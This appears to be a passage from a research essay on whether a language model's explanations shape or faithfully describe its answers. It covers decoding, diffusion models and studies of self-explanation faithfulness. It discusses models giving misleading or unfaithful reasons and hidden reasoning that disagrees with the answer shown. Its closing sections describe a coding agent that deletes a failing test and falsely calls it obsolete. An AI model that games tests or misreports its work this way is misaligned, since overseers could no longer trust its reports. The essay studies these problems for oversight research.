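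A rationale can also determine which answer a user sees if the program generates several complete outputs and keeps one. For example, a model might answer A or B, each followed by its most probable rationale.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of its best rationale, given the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the two together | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Greedy decoding picks A, because it compares only 0.6 with 0.4. A search for the most probable complete text picks B, because 0.12 is more than 0.06. If B's best rationale had a probability below 0.15, the search would also pick A. The probability of the rationale can therefore change which answer the search picks, even though the model's probability for A is 0.6 in both cases.

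Searching for the most probable text favours answers whose explanations are predictable. There may be ten equally good ways to justify answer A, each with a probability of 0.1, but only one stock phrase that people use to justify answer B. B can then win even if its rationale is not a better argument.

The two methods have counterparts that draw at random. Sampling at a low temperature raises each token's probability to a power α and rescales, one token at a time. Power sampling, the subject of *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), does this to the probability of the complete text. If one adds up over all rationales, the chance of an answer y under power sampling is proportional to

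p(y | x)^α × Σ p(c | x, y)^α

Low-temperature sampling uses the first factor. The second factor depends only on the rationales that could follow, and it is larger when a few of them are very likely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves a general version of this split for every token in a text.

Suppose α = 4, A has ten rationales with a probability of 0.1 each, and B has one with 0.3 and seven with 0.1 each. The first factor is 0.1296 for A and 0.0256 for B, so low-temperature sampling gives A about 84% of the time. The second factor is 0.0010 for A and 0.0088 for B. The product of the two factors is 0.00013 for A and 0.00023 for B, so power sampling gives B about 63% of the time.

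In practice the effect may be weaker than the formula implies. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the available methods don't accurately reproduce the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Most chatbots also write one token at a time without comparing complete outputs.

In a simpler form of selection, the program runs the model several times, and a second model, the judge, returns the output it rates most convincing. Suppose the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the judge always rates the rationales for B higher. With four runs, the user gets B unless all four answers are A, which happens with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The user therefore gets B about 87% of the time. Rewriting the rationales before the judge reads them could change the user's answer without changing any answer the model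 wrote. A majority vote avoids this because it counts only the answers.

### Reasons that stay in view

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool and reading the result before it chooses the next call. If it explains its first action a₁ with a rationale c₁ and the tool returns a result o₁, it draws its next action from

p(a₂ | x, a₁, c₁, o₁)

Suppose a coding agent lengthens a timeout and then writes that it did so because the server is slow. That may not have been its reason when it made the change. But the claim is part of its context at the next step, so the agent may look for a way to speed up the server instead of looking for the bug. Snowballing, in which a model defends an early mistake with further false claims, could then affect the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

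Whether an explanation can affect later steps depends on what the developer keeps. If the program deletes old rationales and processes the remaining text afresh, their wording can't influence the next action. The same holds across separate sessions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which of several answers a teenager had written and, once told the correct answer, explained their mistakes. Some explanations were highly self-critical, but each session started from nothing, so none could improve the next judgement. The paper proposes giving the model another case in the same session to test whether its diagnosis helps.

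*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model's earlier reasoning and answer affect its later answer. The models answered borderline questions and then received advice that could be right or wrong. Without their earlier answer in the context, they ended up wrong on 28% to 40% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Replaying a model's own reasoning and answer as its previous turn reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 points when the advice was a bare note and by 16.3 points when it came with a rationale.

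The replay protected wrong answers too. Even without advice, the models corrected 21.4% of their mistakes when the earlier answer was out of view and 8.5% when it was in view. Most of the protection remained when the text was presented as a quotation, so it doesn't depend much on the model recognising its own work. Since the replay always contained both the reasoning and the answer, it's unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

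The advice results give cleaner evidence about rationales. When models could see their own answer and it was wrong, they accepted a correct note 71.4% of the time if it came with its rationale and 23.3% if it didn't. When their answer was correct, they abandoned it after a wrong note 20.5% of the time with a false rationale and 1.9% without one. The rationales came after the first answer and had a large effect on the second. One could test agents the same way by keeping an action and its result fixed, replacing the agent's stated reason with another, and checking whether its next action changed.

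### Explained examples in a prompt

Worked examples in a prompt are a milder case of carry-over, because their explanations come before the answer to the new question.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, added explanations after the answers to the examples in a prompt, on 40 difficult tasks. The explanations improved the answers of large models but not of small ones. They also helped more than carefully matched control texts, which suggests that the models used the connection between an example and its explanation and did not just benefit from a longer prompt. Explanations that the researchers tuned on a small set of questions helped considerably more.

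The experiments on LaMDA and those by Ye and Durrett gave less favourable results in the same year. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Explaining one example can clarify what a puzzling task requires, but it doesn't provide the arithmetic for the next example. Tuning also helped, which suggests that results depend heavily on the quality of the explanations.

### Filling in a masked page

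Everything so far still relies on the causal mask. A diffusion language model has none. In training, the program hides a random share λ of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them from those still visible. In the form given by Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, the loss for one text is

loss = −(1/λ) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), over the hidden positions i

Each position can attend to all the text before and after it. To write a reply, the program starts with a fixed number of masked positions, such as 256. At every step, the model predicts all the tokens that are still masked. The program keeps the prediction with the highest probability, masks the rest again and repeats. It never masks or changes a token it has kept.

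The order of tokens on the page can therefore differ from the order in which they become fixed. The masking argument fails at its second step, because attention at the answer's position averages over the whole sequence, including text further down. A version of the argument based on time instead of position still holds, because tokens that the program fixes after the answer cannot change it. But even before any of the rationale is fixed, the model computes at every masked position, and attention at the answer's position can use the results.

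### Printing the answer first

Yu and colleagues tested two diffusion models on school mathematics problems. LLaDA solved about 55% of them whether it printed its answer first or last, but Dream's accuracy was 46% lower, in relative terms, when it had to print the answer first. The difference is probably due to training, since Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, whereas LLaDA learned from scratch by filling in masks.

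To see when answers become fixed, the researchers wrote 1,000 problems that hide a few numbers in a long passage and ask for the result of a formula. On average, LLaDA fixed its answer after about 10 of 256 steps for X + Y + Z, 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. The program always keeps the most confident prediction, so it fixes easier tokens before answers that the model predicts with low confidence.

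The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these problems under different rules for choosing which token to fix next.

| Model and rule | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident token | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA, random token | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaDA, leftmost token | 64.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 91.8 | 29.4 |

With the default rule, LLaDA's accuracy fell by a relative 17% when it printed the answer first, compared with 68% for Qwen. The third row shows that waiting explains only part of this difference. When the program had to fix tokens from left to right, the answer was complete after 10 to 13 steps, before nearly all of the reasoning, and LLaDA still got 47.2% right. Perhaps the work it does at masked positions helps. LLaDA's accuracy also had less room to fall, because Qwen was far more accurate when it could reason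 first.

Fixing the answer late isn't enough to make it correct either. LLaDA fixed its answers latest on the hardest formula and solved one of 109 problems. On X + Y − Z, it fixed its answers after about 13 steps and accuracy levelled off near 55%, apparently because finding the numbers and combining them were about equally easy for the model, so nothing led it to do one before the other.

### Fixing the answer first

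The reverse can also happen, when a model prints its reasoning above the answer but fixes the answer before most of the reasoning. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the answer became fixed before the median reasoning token. With LLaDA-8B on 1,069 school mathematics problems, this happened in 15.9% of outputs. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the rate to 24.5%, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On competition problems from MATH-500, the rate was 73.9%.

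The researchers then let the program fill in only tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, which forced it to work roughly from left to right. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 76.9% to 82.5% with the plain prompt and from 74.3% to 83.2% with the step-by-step prompt. The restriction corrected 59.5% of the errors where the plain prompt had led to an early answer, but only 16.4% of the other errors. Early answers may be more common on certain kinds of problem, so this comparison alone doesn't show that they caused the errors.

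On MATH-500, the effect of the restriction depended on the number of positions available. With 256 positions, LLaDA-8B wrote 80% of its reasoning after fixing the answer, and the restriction raised accuracy by 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, it wrote only 2% of its reasoning after fixing the answer, and the gain was 0.4 points. Having few positions seems to encourage the model to settle on an answer and then fill the remaining positions with text that can no longer affect it.

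The best causal evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Yeom and colleagues. They turned 640 school problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the option letter, below 280 positions for reasoning. In one condition, the program could not fix the letter until step 140. In another, it could not fix a reasoning token that would otherwise have been fixed at about the same time as the letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

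| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, while delaying a different token instead barely mattered. The delay let more of the reasoning become fixed before the answer and gave the model more passes to revise its prediction, without supplying any information. The experiment can't separate those two benefits. It may also exaggerate how early answers become fixed in normal use, because reserving a position for the letter made the models fill it almost at once. Dream filled it less than 1% of the way through generation, compared with 42% on MATH-500.

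Delaying the answer matters more because a model's confidence isn't a reliable sign that it has done the necessary work. Kim and No show this using the addition of 32-digit numbers. A digit in the sum depends on whether a carry arrives from the right, and a carry can travel through a long run of columns whose digits add up to nine. A model can usually guess correctly from the nearest columns, so it becomes confident without following the carry. On 200 sums with runs of 28 such columns, LLaDA-8B got 8.5% wrong when it fixed its most confident digits first and none wrong when it worked from right to left.

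Some programs for diffusion models can mask a token again after it has been fixed, so the model can again revise it. In one of the small models that Kim and No trained on addition, errors persisted with several methods of this kind. Only a computationally heavy check, which masked each of the 33 digits in turn and had the model predict it again, nearly eliminated them.

### Reconciling the diffusion studies

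*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that these models generate text well in any order. LLaDA solved 53.4% of school mathematics problems when it could fill in tokens in any order, compared with 76.0% when it worked from left to right. Dream's score was 34.1% in any order and 75.0% from left to right. Both models did best when they completed blocks of 32 tokens in sequence, with any order allowed within each block. Unrestricted order clearly helped only on Sudoku, where it raised Dream's score from 17.3% to 61.3%.

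In some of the failures, the model settled on a wrong answer and then wrote a rationale for it. In one problem, the task is to find the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted. LLaDA wrote that eight glasses cost the full price of $5 each, then calculated their cost as 6 × $5. This looks much like GPT-4's false factorisation, except that the rationale appears above the answer.

The papers' results agree more closely than their conclusions. Yu and colleagues report 55% for LLaDA in both orders, which is close to the 53.4% that Horvitz and colleagues found with free choice and more than 20 points below its accuracy in blocks. So printing the answer first did not reduce LLaDA's accuracy, but free choice had already lowered it. Yeom and colleagues got 76.9% with free choice, using a longer canvas and a setting that discourages the model from ending its text early. Horvitz and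 colleagues often saw LLaDA fill much of the canvas with end-of-text tokens, so premature endings probably explain much of the low scores.

The studies also agree on when answers become fixed in competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA fixed its answers after 49 to 73 of 256 steps, or 19% to 29% of the way through, and Yeom and colleagues put the median at 23%. If the answer becomes fixed that early wherever it is printed, printing it before the reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model was making limited use of the reasoning. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a later rationale shaped the answer. The evidence is stronger for the formula (X + Y) × Z, where accuracy kept rising after the model had found the hidden numbers and before it fixed its answer.

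Dream's results are also consistent with this. On MATH-500, Dream tends to write its answers after its reasoning when they come last in the text, but settles them quickly when the format reserves a place for them. An instruction to print the answer first may have a similar effect, which would explain Dream's large drop on school mathematics.

### From the answer back to the reasoning

Since a diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, a developer can also fix the final answer in advance and let the model write the reasoning above it, so that the answer helps determine the reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B-Instruct the correct answers to 1,419 training problems it had failed and had it fill in the reasoning. Two automatic judges rated 38% and 43% of the resulting solutions as correct.

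They then had the base version of LLaDA write reasoning in this way for all 7,473 problems in the training set, and trained it on the results. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, slightly more than the 64.6% it reached after training on solutions written by people. Solutions that LLaDA wrote above a fixed answer also received higher ratings than those it wrote from a hint in the prompt, which is the method used by Zelikman and colleagues.

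## What an explanation given after an answer can reveal about it

Someone who asks a model for its reasons may want a good argument for the answer or a true account of what produced it, and an explanation can provide one without the other. Horvitz and colleagues fixed an answer and had LLaDA fill in the reasoning above it. Even the correct solutions did not describe where the answer had come from, because the researchers had supplied it. When an autoregressive model writes a rationale after its answer, the rationale played no part in producing the answer, but it could still describe what did.

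### A report need not be a cause

Nothing forces an explanation written after an answer to match the computation that produced the answer, which is a reason to distrust it. Training makes a model good at writing the kinds of explanations that people write and raters reward, and a model can write these without describing its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that biases, hallucinations and a tendency to please the user can lead a model to give coherent but misleading reasons.

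However, accurate reports rarely cause what they describe. A witness's statement didn't cause the accident, but it is informative because the accident affected the witness. An explanation can be informative in the same way if the answer and the explanation share a cause:

question → activations → answer

question → activations → explanation

When a transformer writes an explanation, it can use results it computed before answering. Suppose a model with 40 layers detects, at the last token of the prompt, that a number is divisible by 3, and this result first appears in the activations after layer 20. Every later position can read it through attention from layer 21 onward. This remains true if the user waits an hour before asking for reasons, because even if the program running the model has discarded the stored keys and values, it can recompute them from the same text, apart from rounding errors.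 But if the program has deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, the activations from that reasoning are gone too.

A model might also explain its answer correctly without reading anything it stored. It runs the same weights on the same question while it explains, so a detail that swayed the answer may sway the explanation too. Or it may guess correctly. A model that rejects a loan application could cite the applicant's low income because that is a common reason for rejection, and happen to be right.

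Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a self-description to be more than accurate before calling it introspective. The description must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The state's influence on the description must also be internal, meaning it does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. A model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it is not introspecting, since any reader could infer the same.

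Even a grounded explanation can miss part of the cause. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the program draws B at random. The activations at the end of the prompt would have been the same if it had drawn A. They can account for the two probabilities but not for the choice of B, which depended on a random number that the model never received. If a user then asks why the model chose B, it will probably give reasons for B as though B had been the more probable answer.

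### Checking an explanation against the computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also compared some of the model's explanations with its internal computation. The researchers traced how features influenced one another and the output, then tested the results by suppressing or replacing features.

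Researchers asked a model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. It had used two parallel computations. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

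That method gives 95, but the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped its weights until they produced correct sums, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which presumably describe the method schools teach.

In another case, the model's explanation identified a real cause of its answer. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the signs suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active when the model chose its answer. Suppressing them changed the most likely answer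 to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

This doesn't show that the model read the diagnosis from its stored activations, because it could have made the diagnosis again while explaining. One could test this by suppressing the preeclampsia features only until the model has answered, forcing the original answer, and checking whether the explanation still mentions the condition. The two cases are also little evidence of how often explanations are right. The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

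### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's 2026 experiments tested more directly whether a later statement can depend on earlier activations. In one, the experimenter inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. The experimenter then repeated the conversation but added a direction representing bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared. This time the model said the word was intentional.

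The text up to the model's response was the same in both conversations, so its statement about the word must have depended on the activations. Planting the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the timing mattered too. This is good evidence for the shared-cause argument, since it shows that a model's account of an earlier output can draw on what it was computing before that output.

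The experiment also shows how that account can be wrong. The model had not chosen "bread" in either conversation, yet it claimed the word as its own once its activations matched it. It may only have been checking whether the word matched what it had represented, which is much simpler than recalling a reason. Lindsey warns that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow, and that failures of introspection are still the norm. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. They may have invented some of the further details they gave about the experience.

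### Changing what the explanation mentions

Most people who read a model's explanations can't inspect its activations, but they can change the input. If a model gives different diagnoses for two patients who differ only in age, age affected the diagnosis, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation fails this test if it cites a factor that makes no difference to the answer or leaves out one that does.

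*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks of this kind to three types of explanation. The models listed the important words in a text, blanked them out, or rewrote the text so that their answer would change. The explanations' faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper concludes that people can't trust such explanations in general and have no reason to trust free-form ones more, since these checks can't test them.

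*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a single pair of runs can be misleading, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease 60% of the time regardless of the patient's age. If an experimenter runs it once for a young patient and once for an old one, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the two runs will disagree about heart disease, even though age has no effect. Comparing how often the model gives each diagnosis over many runs avoids this error.

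Editing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. If chest pain and an abnormal heart trace would each have been enough for the diagnosis, removing only one leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Someone might then wrongly conclude that an explanation citing both was unfaithful.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

Another approach is to have the model write the edited input itself. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Each model answered a question, revised the question so that its own answer would change to a specified target, and then answered the revised question. The revision counted as valid if the final answer matched the target.

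In one problem, someone fills a box with sweets, and the task is to work out the box's final weight. A Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it for a version of the problem whose answer was 25, it changed the first 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. The model answered 26 when it was given this revised problem.

The table shows the median percentage of valid revisions across the seven models, with the range in brackets. In the last column, the earlier conversation, including the target, was still in the model's context when it answered the revised question.

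| Task | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 94 (42–99) | 86 (32–100) |
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 84 (33–90) | 67 (9–90) |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 82 (65–88) | 94 (35–100) |
| Relation between two sentences | 72 (23–91) | 86 (29–98) |
| Income from census data | 53 (0–100) | 99 (0–100) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 4 (0–13) | 54 (17–86) |

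Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that models are far from able to explain their predictions in this way. The mathematics results are weak evidence for that, because the models had to work backward from an answer to a problem with that answer, without showing any steps. They may have failed because of arithmetic errors, even if they understood their own reasoning. The jump from 4% to 54% probably doesn't reflect better self-knowledge, since a model that can see the target can repeat it.

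High scores can also be misleading. In the film reviews, the valid revisions changed 42% to 80% of the text on average. Rewriting most of a favourable review as an unfavourable one will usually flip the answer, but it doesn't show which words mattered. The census task is more informative because a small change, such as a different occupation, could be enough to flip the answer. In the median case, a model's revisions on that task failed about half the time.

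### Predicting the model's behaviour

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the second case was a real entry that differed from the first in at most two features.

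Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case. It did this once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

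Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised accuracy from 74.00% to 81.38%, which is 28% of the possible 26-point improvement. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The order of the answer and the explanation varied at random, so these results include explanations written before the answer as well as after it.

The explanations might have helped the predictors only because any sensible discussion of the case would. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced them with explanations by other families' models that had given the same answer. The table shows the gains for the three strongest models in each family, as percentages.

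| Model family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than an outsider's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the outsider's explanation achieved about 90% of the gain, so most of the useful information did not require access to the model's workings. The remaining advantage could come from stored activations, or from the same weights processing the case in the same way a second time.

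Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% when they had an explanation. An explanation could produce that improvement just by making the answer sound firm.

Some explanations also misled every predictor, in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. On moral dilemmas, the average gain was only 6%, and for some models the explanations made predictions worse.

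Prediction tests would also be unlikely to expose the false explanation of 36 + 59. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would predict that it adds other two-digit numbers correctly, and would usually be right. A good score shows that an explanation predicts behaviour well in the cases tested, but the explanation may still describe the wrong mechanism.

### Do explanations after the answer predict less?

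*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared post-answer rationales with chains of thought. Three models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, across 1,204 question pairs. In one condition, the models answered and then explained concisely. In another, they reasoned step by step before answering. In a third, the explanation came from a program, which altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer and identified it for GPT-5 mini.

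The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The chains of thought helped five to seven times as much as the explanations given after the answer, but some of that advantage has little to do with revealing how a model decides. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and still added 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models, evidently because they contained a lot of information about the passage. One included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helped GPT-5 mini with a question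 about when the Eastern office was founded. A concise justification has less room for such facts, so its length may matter as much as whether it comes before or after the answer.

An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found no advantage for chains of thought over explanations given after the answer. It used yes/no questions that required general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. When the predictor was a weaker language model, chains of thought raised its accuracy by 30.2 points and explanations given after the answer raised it by 31.5. With a stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. On such questions, either kind of explanation can state the one or two facts that the answer depends on, and the predictor can apply them to a related question. So whether an explanation comes before or after the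 answer doesn't by itself determine how useful it is.

That study also tested 28 people. After they saw explanations by GPT-4, the accuracy of their predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from considering the question twice, because they always made their first prediction without the explanation. Still, a reader who feels much more confident after seeing an explanation may be hardly any better at predicting the model.

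### Hidden reasoning and the explanation shown

Models trained to reason at length often write their reasoning in a separate section and then give the user an explanation. If the reasoning reaches an answer, the explanation comes after that answer, even if the model restates the answer only at the end of the explanation. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two texts in eight Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights.

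They examined cases in which a model had changed its answer after a hint or a change of setting, and looked for three kinds of mismatch:

- The hidden reasoning reached one answer and the model gave the user another.
- The answers agreed, but the explanation didn't match the reasoning. In one example, the model noted privately that its result was not among the options and might be a mistake, then presented option A as correct.
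- Neither text mentioned the hint or setting that had changed the answer.

In the smallest model of each family, the two answers differed in more than 30% of these cases. The rate for ordinary questions could be much lower, because the sample included only cases where the answer had already proved unstable. In all eight models, Yang and colleagues found explanations that left out doubts or guesses.

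Telling the models to keep within a token budget made them leave out influences more often. For Qwen3-8B, it also cut the hidden reasoning from 78% to 33% of the output, so the model had less text in which to mention influences.

The researchers describe these mismatches as "scheming", but their evidence doesn't establish intent to deceive. A small model may miscopy a number, and most explanations that people write also leave out false starts. The hidden reasoning may itself be post-hoc, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the explanation. A mismatch does show that the explanation summarizes the reasoning poorly, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot detect this problem.

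### Using a flawed explanation to judge the answer

Even an unfaithful explanation can help someone judge whether an answer is correct. In a 2022 study of prompts with explained examples, Ye and Durrett found that models often wrote explanations that misstated the passage or did not support their answers, but the answers were more often correct when the explanations had neither fault. Ye and Durrett then scored the explanations automatically, for instance by how closely their wording matched the passage, and used the scores to adjust the models' confidence in their answers. This improved accuracy on all three tasks.

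Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its explanation agrees with the source for 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its answer is then right 73% of the time (54 of 74) when the explanation agrees with the source, and 23% of the time (6 of 26) when it doesn't.

Checking an explanation can expose a wrong answer even if the explanation neither caused the answer nor describes what did. GPT-4's factorisation of 10733 probably did not lead it to its answer, but anyone can multiply the two factors and see that the argument fails. Such checks work partly because snowballing adds false claims to wrong answers. They could become less useful if training rewarded explanations for sounding convincing, because the explanations for wrong answers would then have fewer obvious faults.

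### Reading the reasons for an action

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and then writes that the test was obsolete. The reader can check whether it was. If so, the deletion may be fine, whatever led to it. If not, someone should probably restore the test, but the false claim doesn't prove that the agent knew the test wasn't obsolete when deleting it.

The transcript alone can't show that the agent deleted the test because it was obsolete. To find out, one could run the agent repeatedly on copies of the project, some with a failing test that is obsolete and others with a failing test that is valid. If it deletes both kinds equally often, the stated reason makes no difference to what it does. If it deletes only the obsolete ones, the reason predicts its behaviour well, though the agent may still have reached the decision some other way.

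The reader also can't assume that a factor was irrelevant just because the agent didn't mention it. GPT-5.2's explanation gave a principle about active measures and didn't mention gender, yet swapping the genders changed the model's choice. Similarly, the agent might have deleted the test partly because deleting it made the remaining tests pass.

If the agent admits this, that is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. The agent could be reporting accurately, guessing from the transcript as any reader might, or apologising because training rewarded apologies. Claude, after all, accepted responsibility for a word it had not chosen. Rewarding confessions only for honesty is meant to make them more reliable, but a developer would still need to test them against cases where the true cause is known.

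What the agent wrote before it deleted the test could have influenced the deletion, so that text is worth reading first. If the agent had already written that removing the test was the quickest way to finish, its later claim that the test was obsolete seems much less credible. Developers who want to question the agent afterwards should keep that earlier reasoning in its context, because without it the agent has to explain the deletion from little more than the reader can see.
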